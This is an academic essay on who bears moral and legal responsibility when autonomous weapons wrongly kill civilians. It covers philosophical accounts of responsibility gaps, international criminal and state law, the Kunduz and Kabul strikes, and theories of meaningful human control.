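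This refutes the general claim that a partly autonomous agent shields whoever sends it out from responsibility, but it does not show that every commander who launches an autonomous weapon is to blame. Kony wanted unjust killings, and the driving instructor knows that the learner drives worse than a qualified driver. A commander, however, might have good evidence that his drone makes fewer mistakes than his soldiers, in which case entrusting it with the task is not obviously negligent.

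### The commander who knowingly takes a risk

A commander, like the driver with epilepsy, may be to blame for an earlier choice to take a risk. Miller applies this to politicians as well, and says that designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share the responsibility. Wood and Rebera say that using an unpredictable system may be negligent if its users can foresee danger.

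Sparrow's worry about fairness has less force against this view, which blames the commander for launching the weapon, something he did control. But he may not know what sort of mistake to guard against. Wood and Rebera describe software that flags an unarmed person as a threat for reasons hidden in its training. Someone reviewing the footage can see that the person is unarmed, but if the same software controls an autonomous weapon, nobody may get the chance to look. The commander also cannot choose an area or an hour that avoids a mistake nobody has discovered yet. He can still foresee that there will be mistakes of some kind, so he has to decide how many are acceptable.

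Engineers face this question with every bridge. A bridge must meet a standard of reliability, which Simpson and Müller call its tolerance level. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and if it collapses because someone drove a seven-ton lorry over it when it was marked for five tons, the driver is to blame. But if a bridge that met a proper standard falls in a flood expected once in 300 years, perhaps no one is to blame, because making it stronger would have taken resources that people needed more elsewhere.

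Simpson and Müller apply the same scheme to weapons. Public authorities must set and enforce a standard, engineers must meet it, and commanders must use the weapon only within its limits. Anyone who fails in these duties is to blame for the resulting deaths. Even if everyone does their part, the weapon may kill some civilians, and nobody will be to blame for those deaths. Simpson and Müller accept this gap in blame but deny that it makes the weapon wrong.

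They set two conditions on the standard. The weapon must expose civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and the remaining risk must be as low as technically feasible. They compare this to building a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam may burst, which is a new danger to the villagers, but they are better off if their overall risk of drowning falls.

### One mistake in a thousand engagements

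Suppose tests show that the drone in the delegated case wrongly kills a civilian in one of every 1,000 engagements. If an army uses such drones in 2,000 engagements, the expected number of mistaken killings is 2,000 × 0.001 = 2. If one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all 2,000 engagements avoid a mistake is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.135. The chance of at least one mistaken killing is therefore 1 − 0.135, or about 86%.

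The more of these engagements a person authorises, the more confidently they can foresee a mistaken killing. A commander who sends drones on 20 of them runs only a 2% risk of a mistaken killing. The general who approves the drones for the whole campaign can be fairly sure that they will kill a civilian, although she cannot know whom. If blame depends on foreseeing a probable death, the general is a better candidate for blame than the commander who launched the drone that killed the farmer.

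But foreseeing deaths is not enough for blame, because anyone who runs an army can foresee some. Blame also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose soldiers doing the same work would make three mistakes in every 1,000 engagements, so that six civilians would be expected to die. If nobody could feasibly make the drones safer, the general meets both of Simpson and Müller's conditions. She is then not to blame for the risk or the deaths, though the farmer's family can still ask her to justify her choice.

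Now suppose that soldiers would make only one mistake in 2,000 engagements. The general has then doubled the expected number of deaths without a good reason. She is to blame for imposing that risk even if nobody dies, which has about a 14% chance of happening. It is harder to justify blaming her for any particular death, such as the farmer's, because one civilian would probably have died anyway, and it might have been him.

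The error rate per engagement doesn't reflect the number of attacks, and cheap drones may lead an army to attack more often. If soldiers would have carried out only 500 attacks, at three mistakes per 1,000, 1.5 civilians would be expected to die, fewer than with the more accurate drones. Simpson and Müller's first condition accounts for this because it concerns the total risk to civilians.

The risk may also fall on different people. Simpson and Müller take an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11, but by raising the risk for a million people to 1 in 100,000. Those million people have a complaint, because the second policy makes them less safe for the sake of others. Farmers whose tools look like rifles might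 be in the same position. If drones protect most civilians better than soldiers would but endanger these farmers more, the lower death toll does not justify the drones to the farmers.

Finally, real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because every drone runs the same software. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the drones tend to mistake local tools for weapons, in which case they wrongly kill someone in one engagement out of ten, and that otherwise they make no mistakes. The expected number of deaths over 2,000 engagements is still two, but there is now a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of about 200. The first death is then a warning, and a general who hears that a drone has killed a farmer with a hoe and carries on without investigating is reckless in a way that she was not at the start.

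Matthias would say that none of this identifies a responsible person. He remarks that if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, that does not rule out errors or usefully answer the question of responsibility. He is right that an error rate does not identify who is responsible, but it helps us decide whether someone took an unreasonable risk, and a person can deserve blame for that.

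### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept most of Sparrow's argument but think he overlooks the possibility that someone could volunteer to be held responsible. A president or general could agree, as a condition of holding office, to take the blame or praise for whatever autonomous weapons do, even if she had no other part in causing the deaths. Champagne and Tonkens call this a "blank check" and compare the signatory to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for her officers' conduct as part of the job. The signatory gets the prestige of high office in return, and because she has freely consented, she is not a scapegoat. They think the army should not use the weapons if nobody is willing to sign.

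Under the proposal, an official who expects to be punished for massacres would have a strong motive to insist on reliable weapons. Champagne and Tonkens argue that volunteers would become harder to find after each disaster, because people learn from the past. This is their answer to the cynical objection that a new official would sign each time and the killing would resume.

The signatory can consent to explain what happened, to resign and perhaps even to go to prison, but she probably cannot make herself deserve blame by consenting to it. A mother who offers to serve her son's sentence does not become guilty of his crime. Champagne and Tonkens reply that such objections simply assume that a person must have caused an act to be responsible for it, and they suggest dropping that assumption for automated warfare. But blame seems to depend on what a person did or failed to do, and the signatory's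 only relevant act was to sign. She deserves blame for that if she didn't check how reliable the weapons were, but if she checked carefully, she has promised to suffer for something that was not her fault.

The proposal is a better answer to Sparrow's point about respect, since he asks only that someone accept responsibility or be capable of being held responsible. A general who publicly accepts responsibility for every death treats the dead as people whose deaths someone must answer for. But she cannot tell the farmer's family why anyone wanted to attack him.

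### Groups and crowds

Sparrow considers only individuals and the machine. In 2021 the philosopher Isaac Taylor argued that groups might be responsible instead. An army or a defence ministry can make decisions and change its procedures, and it may have known all it needed to even if that knowledge was spread among people who never met. The farmer's family could then blame the army without having to identify a guilty officer.

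This may not satisfy Sparrow, who connects blame with punishment and punishment with suffering. Champagne and Tonkens argue that fining a company works only because it hurts the people in it. If an army pays compensation out of taxes, the payment may hurt nobody involved in the strike. Still, we resent institutions and expect them to apologise, so suffering may be too narrow a test. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

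Miller prefers to divide collective responsibility among the members of the group. He describes a soldier who reports a man apparently burying a bomb. A drone crew study video of the man, their commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each is responsible for their own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the man's death. Miller adds that institutions can close gaps in responsibility by creating roles with new duties.

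His account suits a crew who work together, because he defines joint action by a goal that the participants share and know they share. It is less suited to the many people behind an autonomous weapon. An engineer who labelled photographs for a civilian company, years before the army bought its software, did not share the aim of attacking anyone on that track. A commenter on Robillard's post raised the related problem that, even if someone is always responsible in principle, the chain from training the software to firing the weapon may be so long that nobody can work out who it is.

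Kiener draws the opposite conclusion from the same long chain, arguing in *AI and Responsibility* that AI leaves us with too many responsible people. In his sense, a person is answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they helped cause it and had a duty to guard against harms of that kind. When a self-driving vehicle kills someone, the people answerable may include the software engineers, the testers, the officials who checked compliance, the designers of the display and the user. The hard part is dealing with so many of them in practice.

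Kiener and Sparrow can both be right, because Kiener uses "responsibility" to mean answerability, while Sparrow mostly uses it to mean blame. But Kiener's view challenges Sparrow's first premise. If respect for the dead requires only that someone answer for the killing, the use of autonomous weapons may easily meet that requirement. Sparrow needs to explain why respect requires a person who could deserve punishment, especially since nobody deserves punishment for killing a fighter lawfully.

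### Whether a gap would be bad

Some philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but deny that they are always a problem. Peter Königs, for example, has argued that autonomous machines may create such gaps without giving us reason to worry about them. One reply is that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This reply settles little, because we could give the situation another name and still ask whether it is bad.

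The error-rate example gives Königs some support. Suppose an army could fight with soldiers, who would wrongly kill six civilians through carelessness, or with drones, which would wrongly kill two through nobody's fault. Few civilians in the area would choose the soldiers just so that there would be someone to blame. This suggests that a responsibility gap can be acceptable if it comes with fewer wrongful deaths. Sparrow would reply that responsibility is a condition of fighting justly, and that armies may not trade it for better results. To defend that claim, he has to rely on his appeal to respect, because his practical argument, that responsibility keeps armies in check, would favour the drones if they really did kill fewer civilians.

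John Danaher has gone further and argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. People sometimes face tragic choices that leave them feeling guilty whatever they do, and a machine could relieve them of that burden. The idea is more attractive in a hospital that must ration treatment than in a war, where the burden of killing may help restrain soldiers.

Danaher had earlier warned that people want to punish someone when an agent causes harm, and may still want to when nobody deserves punishment. He called this a "retribution gap". People might then blame an innocent programmer or commander. Manufacturers might steer the blame towards their machines, and the public might lose trust in the law.

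### Whom people blame

Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested how people respond to a version of Sparrow's example. They recruited 398 people online and excluded those who failed an attention check, answered too quickly or were not native speakers of the survey language. This left 103 participants in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. All of them read about a General Smith who sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory. The pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. Participants were randomly assigned to read that the pilot was either an experienced human called Woods or EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". They then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how causally and morally responsible the pilot and the general each were.

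Participants were quite willing to hold the AI system morally responsible, and they partly excused humans who worked with such systems. This is evidence against Sparrow's remark that people typically baulk at the idea of a morally responsible machine. It does not show that the machine is responsible, because people can be wrong about that. Kneer and Christen themselves think hardly any philosopher would defend blaming robots.

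Other experiments have had mixed results. Kneer and Christen report that Daniel Shank and Alyssa DeSanti used real cases in which AI had broken moral norms and found that people judged the AI less harshly than they judged humans. Several other teams found that people blamed machines as much as humans or more. People's judgments seem to depend heavily on the situation.

The description of EMEX2 may also have influenced the participants. People may blame a system more readily if they read that it makes its own decisions than if it is described as comparing outlines with a profile. Armies and manufacturers can also choose such descriptions. If the public hears that the drone "decided" to attack the farmer, people may excuse a commander who launched it recklessly, even though he deserves blame and there was no responsibility gap.

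## Who can be held to account in law

A commander may deserve blame for launching a drone recklessly, and a court may still have to acquit him. Prosecutors must prove that his conduct fits a crime defined in a treaty or statute, and that he had the state of mind the definition requires. In the delegated case, the farmer's family might want to see the commander, his superiors, or the people who built the drone prosecuted. They might also want compensation from the state or the manufacturer.

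### Intent and knowledge

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for war crimes under the Rome Statute, a 1998 treaty. The United States, Russia and China have not joined, but lawyers usually start from the Statute's definitions. One of the war crimes it defines is intentionally directing attacks against civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting.

Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, argues that the commander directed an attack against the farmer, even though the drone found him. Whoever uses a weapon for a military attack is the attacker, even if an algorithm identifies and engages the target. Likewise, a crew whose missile fails and hits a house instead of a barracks still launched the attack, and their guilt depends on what they knew and intended.

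At the ICC, prosecutors would not have to prove that the launch caused the farmer's death. Corn (2024) points out in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability* that the definitions of war crimes in attacks almost always refer to conduct, not results. An important exception is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, which requires death or serious injury for its parallel crimes.

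The difficulty is Article 30 of the Statute, under which a person is guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge, unless another provision says otherwise. They must mean to engage in the conduct and be aware of any circumstance that makes it criminal, such as the victim being a civilian. If the crime includes a consequence, they must mean to cause it or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. The commander meant to launch the drone, but he did not know that it would attack a civilian, so he did not commit this crime. For the same reason, the operator in the direct case, who mistook the farmer for a fighter, is not guilty either.

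A prosecutor might try to use error rates to prove that a general knew an attack would hit a civilian. A general who approves drones for a whole campaign can expect a mistaken killing, but if the drones make one mistake in 1,000 engagements, any particular attack is very unlikely to be a mistake, so the general would not know that it will hit a civilian. A claim of knowledge would be more plausible if the drones confused tools with rifles so often that they were virtually certain to attack a farmer when used in farming country.

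### Recklessness

A person is reckless if they knowingly take a serious risk without good reason. Many European legal systems have a similar concept, *dolus eventualis*, for someone who foresees a possible harm and accepts it. The commander who launches his drone among farmers, knowing it cannot tell their tools from rifles, is probably still not guilty under Article 30, because he knew only of a risk. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the ICC's decision in the Katanga case confirms that neither recklessness nor *dolus eventualis* is enough.

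The tribunal that tried war crimes from the former Yugoslavia was less strict. In 2003 it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops had sniped at and shelled civilians in besieged Sarajevo. According to Gaeta, the tribunal seems to have required only that the attacker intended the attack and should have been aware that the victims were civilians. A court that followed this approach could convict the reckless commander. But the ICC's guide to the definitions, the Elements of Crimes, requires intent for both the attack and the victims' civilian status.

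Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, defended the broader reading in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021). If recklessness counted, the law could punish someone who knowingly accepts the risk of killing civilians in an attack that uses artificial intelligence. But Bo also found that even this lower standard would not be met in most cases where people and machines work together, because the machines change what people can notice. A commander who has watched his drone perform well for months may not know that a hoe can cause it to make a mistake. Under the broader reading, he could therefore be punished only if he had ignored a warning.

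### Commanders and the missing subordinate

Article 28 of the Statute looks more promising because it has a lower standard of knowledge. It makes military commanders criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective command and control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Negligence can therefore be enough to convict a commander, even if he didn't order the crimes.

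Command responsibility, however, requires that someone under the commander has committed a crime, and a drone cannot commit one because it has no criminal intent. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) makes this its first objection to applying the doctrine to autonomous weapons. Even if courts ignored that requirement, the commander might have no way of knowing what the machine was about to do. He could not punish it, and he might lose contact with it or be too slow to stop it. Oddly, then, a commander is a criminal under Article 28 of the Rome Statute if he carelessly overlooks signs that his soldiers are murdering farmers, but not if he overlooks signs that his drone is killing them.

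Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, accepts that command responsibility does not apply between a commander and a machine, but it does apply between a commander and the machine's operators. If an operator deliberately set the drone to hunt farmers, his commander could be guilty of failing to stop him. Prosecutors would not need the operator's name, because the Yugoslav tribunal held in the Orić case that they need only show the culprit belonged to a group under the commander's control. Command responsibility does not help the farmer's family if nobody had criminal intent.

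Human Rights Watch also asks whether a mistake by one drone would put a commander on notice about every drone of the same model. It should, because they run the same software, whereas one soldier's crime is much weaker evidence about the next soldier. Heller likewise thinks an operator could hardly plead ignorance if he kept using a weapon that had already behaved unpredictably. But being on notice makes no difference under Article 28, because it requires a crime. Notice would matter if the law punished recklessness, or if commanders had a duty to supervise their weapons.

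A duty to stop an autonomous weapon could take the place of command responsibility. Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* presents Bo's work on this idea with the example of a weapon programmed to attack military targets such as tanks, which instead attacks a bus full of civilians. A person who knows what the weapon is about to do, can stop it and has a duty to do so could be guilty of their own failure to act, even if no subordinate is guilty of a crime.

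It is uncertain whether existing law allows a commander to be convicted for letting an autonomous weapon's attack go ahead. *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2022) explains that some legal systems treat failing to prevent harm as equivalent to causing it, but apparently only for crimes that require a result. Additional Protocol I defines its crimes that way, but the Rome Statute does not. A national court that applied the Protocol might therefore be able to convict such a commander, while the ICC could not.

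The commander must also be able to supervise the drone. If he has live video and a way to recall the drone, and he watches it approach a man who is plainly hoeing, he knows enough to be guilty if he lets it attack. If the drone flies out of contact, his last chance to prevent the death was before the launch, so a useful duty would have to cover his decisions then too. It might require him to learn what the drone mistakes for a weapon, choose the area accordingly and ground the drone after a known error. Legislators could make a serious breach punishable whether or not anyone died, so that two equally reckless commanders would be treated alike even if only one of them caused a death.

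### Developers

War crimes must be connected to an armed conflict. Gaeta argues that programmers usually work in peacetime and not for any particular war, so they cannot, in principle, be responsible for war crimes when a weapon fails. She mentions a possible exception based on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be illegal. If the individuals who develop and acquire weapons also had this duty, a serious breach might make them criminally responsible. Bo is more willing to hold programmers responsible, because they partly decide how a weapon will behave after someone activates it.

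Heller gives an example in which a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know it could make this mistake, but the programmer knew from testing it. Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime. This is doubtful, because an accomplice normally has to assist someone else's crime, and the officer acted in good faith. Also, the Rome Statute punishes aiding only when the helper's purpose is to facilitate the crime, and a programmer who hides a flaw probably just wants to keep the contract. National laws on manslaughter or fraud may fit this conduct better.

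The family could instead sue for damages, where proving carelessness can be enough. Human Rights Watch examined this option under American law, assuming that if it fails in a country so friendly to lawsuits, it is unlikely to work elsewhere. The US government is immune from suits over policy choices, combat in wartime and harm that occurs abroad, and the farmer's death could fall under all three exceptions. Military contractors share the immunity for combat. They are also protected if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of.

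Without these immunities, the family would still have to show that the drone was defective. The farmer's death would not prove it, because even a weapon that works as designed may kill civilians. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) adds that victims may be unable to get the information they need about software that even its operators do not understand. It also warns that armies might use autonomous weapons more freely if they expected manufacturers to bear responsibility.

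Immunity can also protect governments and manufacturers from lawsuits when people, rather than autonomous weapons, decide to fire. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. American courts rejected suits by the victims' relatives against both the government and the maker of the air-defence system.

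### The state

A state can be responsible under international law even if no one is guilty of a crime. SIPRI (2022), a peace research institute in Stockholm, sets out two basic conditions: the conduct must be attributable to the state, and it must breach one of the state's international obligations. The state must then end the violation if it is continuing and make full reparation for the injury.

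Attribution is the easier condition to meet. The legal scholar Bérénice Boutin argues that if no operator can intervene once a weapon is active, the link between human conduct and the breach may be too weak for attribution. Gaeta replies that this is a misunderstanding of what an act of the state is, because armed forces are organs of the state and their attacks are its acts, whatever weapon they use.

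It is harder to say whether killing the farmer breached an obligation. The general law of state responsibility does not require fault, but a particular rule may. Some lawyers think the rule of distinction covers only deliberate attacks on civilians. On their view, a commander who honestly took everyone in the area for a fighter did not breach it. SIPRI notes that an attack may still be unlawful as indiscriminate if the attacker was reckless or indifferent about who would be hit. Gaeta holds that even an honest and reasonable mistake can breach the prohibition on attacking civilians. If she is right, the state owes reparation for the farmer's death no matter how careful the commander was.

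The claim would normally belong to the farmer's government, not his family. Iran sued the United States over the airliner at the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the victims' families without admitting legal liability. If the farmer's own government launched the drone in a civil war, the family would need another state to act. Other states can invoke some obligations owed to the whole international community, but they have little incentive to do so for one farmer.

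### War torts

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, wants to avoid the question of fault. Bo quotes her remark that the law of armed conflict "has a built-in accountability gap". In domestic law, a driver who injures someone may owe damages in tort, the law of civil wrongs, even if they committed no crime. The law of war has no general equivalent. In 2016 Crootof proposed one for autonomous weapons, which would make states liable for "war torts" when such weapons seriously violated humanitarian law, even if no individual had criminal intent. In 2022 she extended the proposal to other weapons, and to lawful attacks that harm civilians.

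Under this wider proposal, the farmer's family would have to prove only that an attack killed him and who carried it out, not what the commander knew or why the software made its mistake. The state would have a reason to make its weapons safer, because it would pay for every such death. If drones wrongly killed fewer civilians than soldiers did, the state would save money by using them, and would save more by improving them.

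Human Rights Watch considered a similar no-fault scheme in 2015 and rejected it as a substitute for accountability. It doubted that many governments would agree to one, and objected that payment without fault condemns no one and does not recognise the victim as wronged. Crootof's proposal does not have to do either, because she wants war torts to exist alongside war crimes. But it cannot give the family anyone to blame. It would go some way towards giving them an explanation if the body hearing the claims published its findings about each death instead of only issuing payments.

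### Whether human soldiers leave the same gap

Human Rights Watch bases its case for a ban on the purposes of punishment, which are to deter further crimes and to show victims that their rights counted. International law also obliges states to prosecute war crimes. If an autonomous weapon did something that would be a crime if a soldier did it with criminal intent, there might be nobody to punish, and the weapon might do it again before any commander had enough warning to be responsible.

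Heller, who has advised the ICC's prosecutor on war crimes, replies that this is an objection to autonomous weapons only if they leave a larger gap than soldiers do. He lists cases in which soldiers kill civilians without committing a crime: wind carries a bomb aimed at a military base into a nearby neighbourhood, a soldier fires at an ambulance he believes is a tank, or a drone operator mistakes funeral mourners for Taliban fighters. In Heller's view, a soldier who acts on an honest but mistaken belief of this kind commits no war crime, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. He concludes that autonomous weapons leave the same kind of gap as soldiers, and that the objection depends on whether they will make such mistakes more often.

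Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, objects to treating the existing gap as inevitable, though she does not deny that it is large. Calling a death a mistake can hide failures throughout an organisation. She cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's account of how this happens in air strikes: the analyst blames the commander for wanting a low casualty estimate, the commander blames the intelligence, and everyone can feel innocent. Bo also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison, because there are no good statistics on how often soldiers attack the wrong people. In practice, people and software increasingly choose targets together, so both contribute to many errors.

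Heller's argument is a good reply to the claim that autonomy creates a wholly new accountability gap, but it does not justify the gap. Bo is right that one failure of accountability does not excuse another. Her remedy, a greater focus in criminal law on foreseeable risks and failures of oversight, would also apply to careless soldiers.

### Kunduz and Kabul

Two American strikes in Afghanistan give reason to doubt campaigners' frequent assumption that if a person decides to attack, someone will be accountable when the attack goes wrong.

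In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. According to the charity, 42 people died, including 24 patients and 14 staff. The hospital was on a list of places that American forces were not to attack, but the crew had taken off in a hurry without it. Their target was a building several hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized. Their targeting system directed them to an empty field, so they searched for a building that matched a verbal description and settled on the hospital. The American commander on the ground, who authorised the strike, could not see either building.

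US Central Command published its investigation in April 2016. It blamed human error, fatigue and equipment failures, and found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It nonetheless concluded there had been no war crime, because nobody had known the building was a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people, with measures ranging from removal from command to reprimands and retraining, but none faced criminal charges. The charity asked for an independent international inquiry and did not get one.

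The Kabul strike took place on 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. An American drone crew followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing it belonged to an Islamic State attacker, and then fired a missile at it in the courtyard of a house. The missile killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The Pentagon at first defended the strike and admitted the mistake only on 17 September, after journalists had investigated.

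Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and reported in November that it resulted from errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication, but that nobody had broken the law. A child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, though he said this was easy to miss in real time. In December the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted his commanders' advice to punish no one.

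These two strikes are notorious failures and not a fair sample, so they cannot show how often human decisions lead to accountability, but they do show that a human decision does not guarantee it. In both cases the attackers had decided to attack a particular target, and in Kabul they had hours to think about it. Investigators could ask them what they saw and why they believed it, which they could not usefully ask a drone, but the answers did not lead to a trial.

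The victims received little compensation either. After Kunduz, the United States offered $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured, as a gesture of condolence, without accepting that it owed anything. At that rate, 42 deaths cost about $250,000, which is too little to affect how an army plans its strikes. A system of war torts would need to set much higher sums to have the effect Crootof wants.

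### Which gaps come from autonomy

One way to separate the two sources is to replace the drone in the delegated case with a soldier who has the same view of the farmer. If a careful observer at that distance would also have taken the tool for a rifle, nobody has committed a crime when the soldier fires and kills the farmer. The gap exists even without autonomy, because the law of war crimes excuses honest mistakes, as it did in Kunduz and Kabul. The ICC's exclusion of recklessness and the immunity of governments and contractors also apply regardless of who or what selects the target.

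If anyone who looked would have seen a man with a hoe, a soldier would either have held his fire or killed someone he knew to be a civilian, which is a war crime. When the drone kills the farmer, nobody knows he is a civilian. Sparrow's example of the surrendering column is similar, because a human pilot would have understood what the soldiers were doing. Heller would class these deaths with those caused by a malfunctioning missile, and legally he may be right. But autonomy has removed the person whose knowledge would have either saved the victims or made the killing a crime. The gap in accountability is wider still because there is no subordinate under Article 28 and the programmers are far removed from the war.

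The two gaps need different remedies. A law that punished recklessness would apply to a commander who ignored reports that his drone attacked farmers, and to a gunner who fired without making an obvious check. Requiring a person to approve each target would help only if that person could see what the machine had missed. If the approval takes 20 seconds and the screen shows little more than the software's own conclusion, the person may also make an honest mistake, which the law would excuse.

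## What kind of control makes a person responsible

Even when a weapon can't fire without an operator's approval, an operator who approves a strike after 20 seconds may have almost no influence on whom it kills. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Peter Asaro. A person in a room must press a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. She fires the weapon, but she knows nothing about the target and would press the button no matter who was there.

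A person can rely on machines and remain in control. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range learns about it only from sensors and computers, and a computer guides the missile. Horowitz and Scharre think she is still in control, because she combines the sensor data with what she knows about the weapon, the possible targets and the situation, and judges whether the attack is lawful.

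### What the person must know and be able to do

From the ways armed forces already use weapons, Horowitz and Scharre derive three components of meaningful human control:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Proper design, testing and training give them effective control over the weapon.

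Horowitz and Scharre reject stricter standards. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts who want limits on military robots, said that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that nobody who used a catapult had such awareness, and nobody can call back a thrown stone. A standard that almost no weapon in history meets cannot show what is new about autonomy. But the power to call off an attack matters more when a weapon searches for targets for an hour than when a stone lands within seconds, before much can change.

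Article 36 (2016) lists four elements of control. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent to its users. Users need accurate information about the outcome they want, how the weapon works and where it will operate. Someone must make a timely judgement and act on it, and may need a way to intervene later. A framework of accountability must cover the commander and the people who produce and maintain the weapon.

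Article 36 adds that predictability depends on the surroundings as well as the weapon. In equally complex environments, a larger area or a longer mission means less control, because people come and go and the commander's aims may change. A wide stretch of sea can still be easier to understand than a small village. In the delegated case, the commander's information about the farm track may be an hour old when the drone attacks, and the farmer may have arrived since.

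### Catching failures, bearing accountability and deciding

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini begin with three roles for the human. The first is to act as a fail-safe, so that a malfunction does not lead to an attack on civilians or to excessive harm. The second is to ensure that the legal conditions for holding someone responsible exist if the weapon breaks the law. The third is to exercise moral agency, so that a person, not a machine, makes the decisions that affect the lives, bodies and property of people, including combatants.

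Each role requires different powers. To catch a failure, a person needs evidence that does not come from the faulty software, enough time to examine it, and a working way to stop the attack. They do not need to have chosen the target, and an automatic cut-out might do part of the job better.

A person can be accountable for an attack even if she can't stop it once it has begun. An officer who fires a missile at a building she knows is a working hospital can be guilty of a war crime even if nobody could have recalled the missile. She is accountable only if she had authority over the launch and knew what she was doing, and a court needs evidence of both.

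Moral agency requires a person to make the decision herself, for reasons she has considered. A supervisor who can only veto a weapon's choices may catch many failures without ever deciding that a particular person should die. Whether someone must decide that about each person is a further question. A commander who delegates an attack to a drone does make a real decision to launch it, and a court can examine that decision. But he cannot act as a fail-safe if the drone flies out of contact.

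### Guidance control

In 1998, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued influentially that responsibility requires what they call guidance control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt this idea to machines in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

Fischer and Ravizza look first at the process that led to the action, such as deliberation, habit or panic, which they call its mechanism. For the person to be responsible, this mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons. This means that if there had been a strong reason to act differently, the person, acting from the same mechanism, would have recognised that reason and acted on it in a wide enough range of circumstances. A man with agoraphobia may see someone in the street who needs help and recognise that he ought to go out, but be unable to do so because of his fear.

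The imagined alternatives only show what the actual mechanism is like, and the person need not have been able to bring them about. John Locke described a man who gladly stays in a room to talk to a friend, unaware that someone has locked the door. He could not have left, but he still stayed because he judged it worth doing.

The mechanism must also be the person's own. People make it their own when they recognize, on good evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may react to them morally because of those effects. A victim of brainwashing might respond well to reasons, but through a mechanism that somebody else put there. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has knowingly chosen a random mechanism and remains responsible for the result. So does a commander who launches a drone he knows is somewhat unpredictable.

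### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism beyond one person's mind to include the weapon, the displays and everyone who designs or operates the system. They then turn Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions into necessary conditions of meaningful human control.

Tracking replaces responsiveness to reasons. It borrows from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which a person knows something only if their belief would have been different had the facts been different. Applied to a weapon that ought to spare children, it has three parts:

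- If children were present, the system would register that they were.
- If no children were present, it would not register any.
- If their presence gave the relevant people a reason to hold fire, the system would hold fire.

No system gets this right every time, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for a threshold of reliability. But a high test score is not enough. They describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs and none of the husky ones. It would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. Similarly, if only fighters carry long objects in a drone's tests, the drone might pass them all and then attack a farmer carrying a long tool.

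Tracing, which replaces ownership of the mechanism, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the programmers know a drone's limits but assume that commanders will allow for them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the drone. No one person has both kinds of understanding, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this as a responsibility gap.

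Tracing also creates duties before anything goes wrong. A pilot should check before take-off that the aircraft's automatic systems will let her do what she ought to do in an emergency. If she skips the check and the systems later prevent her from avoiding a collision, her responsibility traces back to the skipped check. Engineers must design the aircraft so that she can make the check.

### Testing the conditions on the farmer's death

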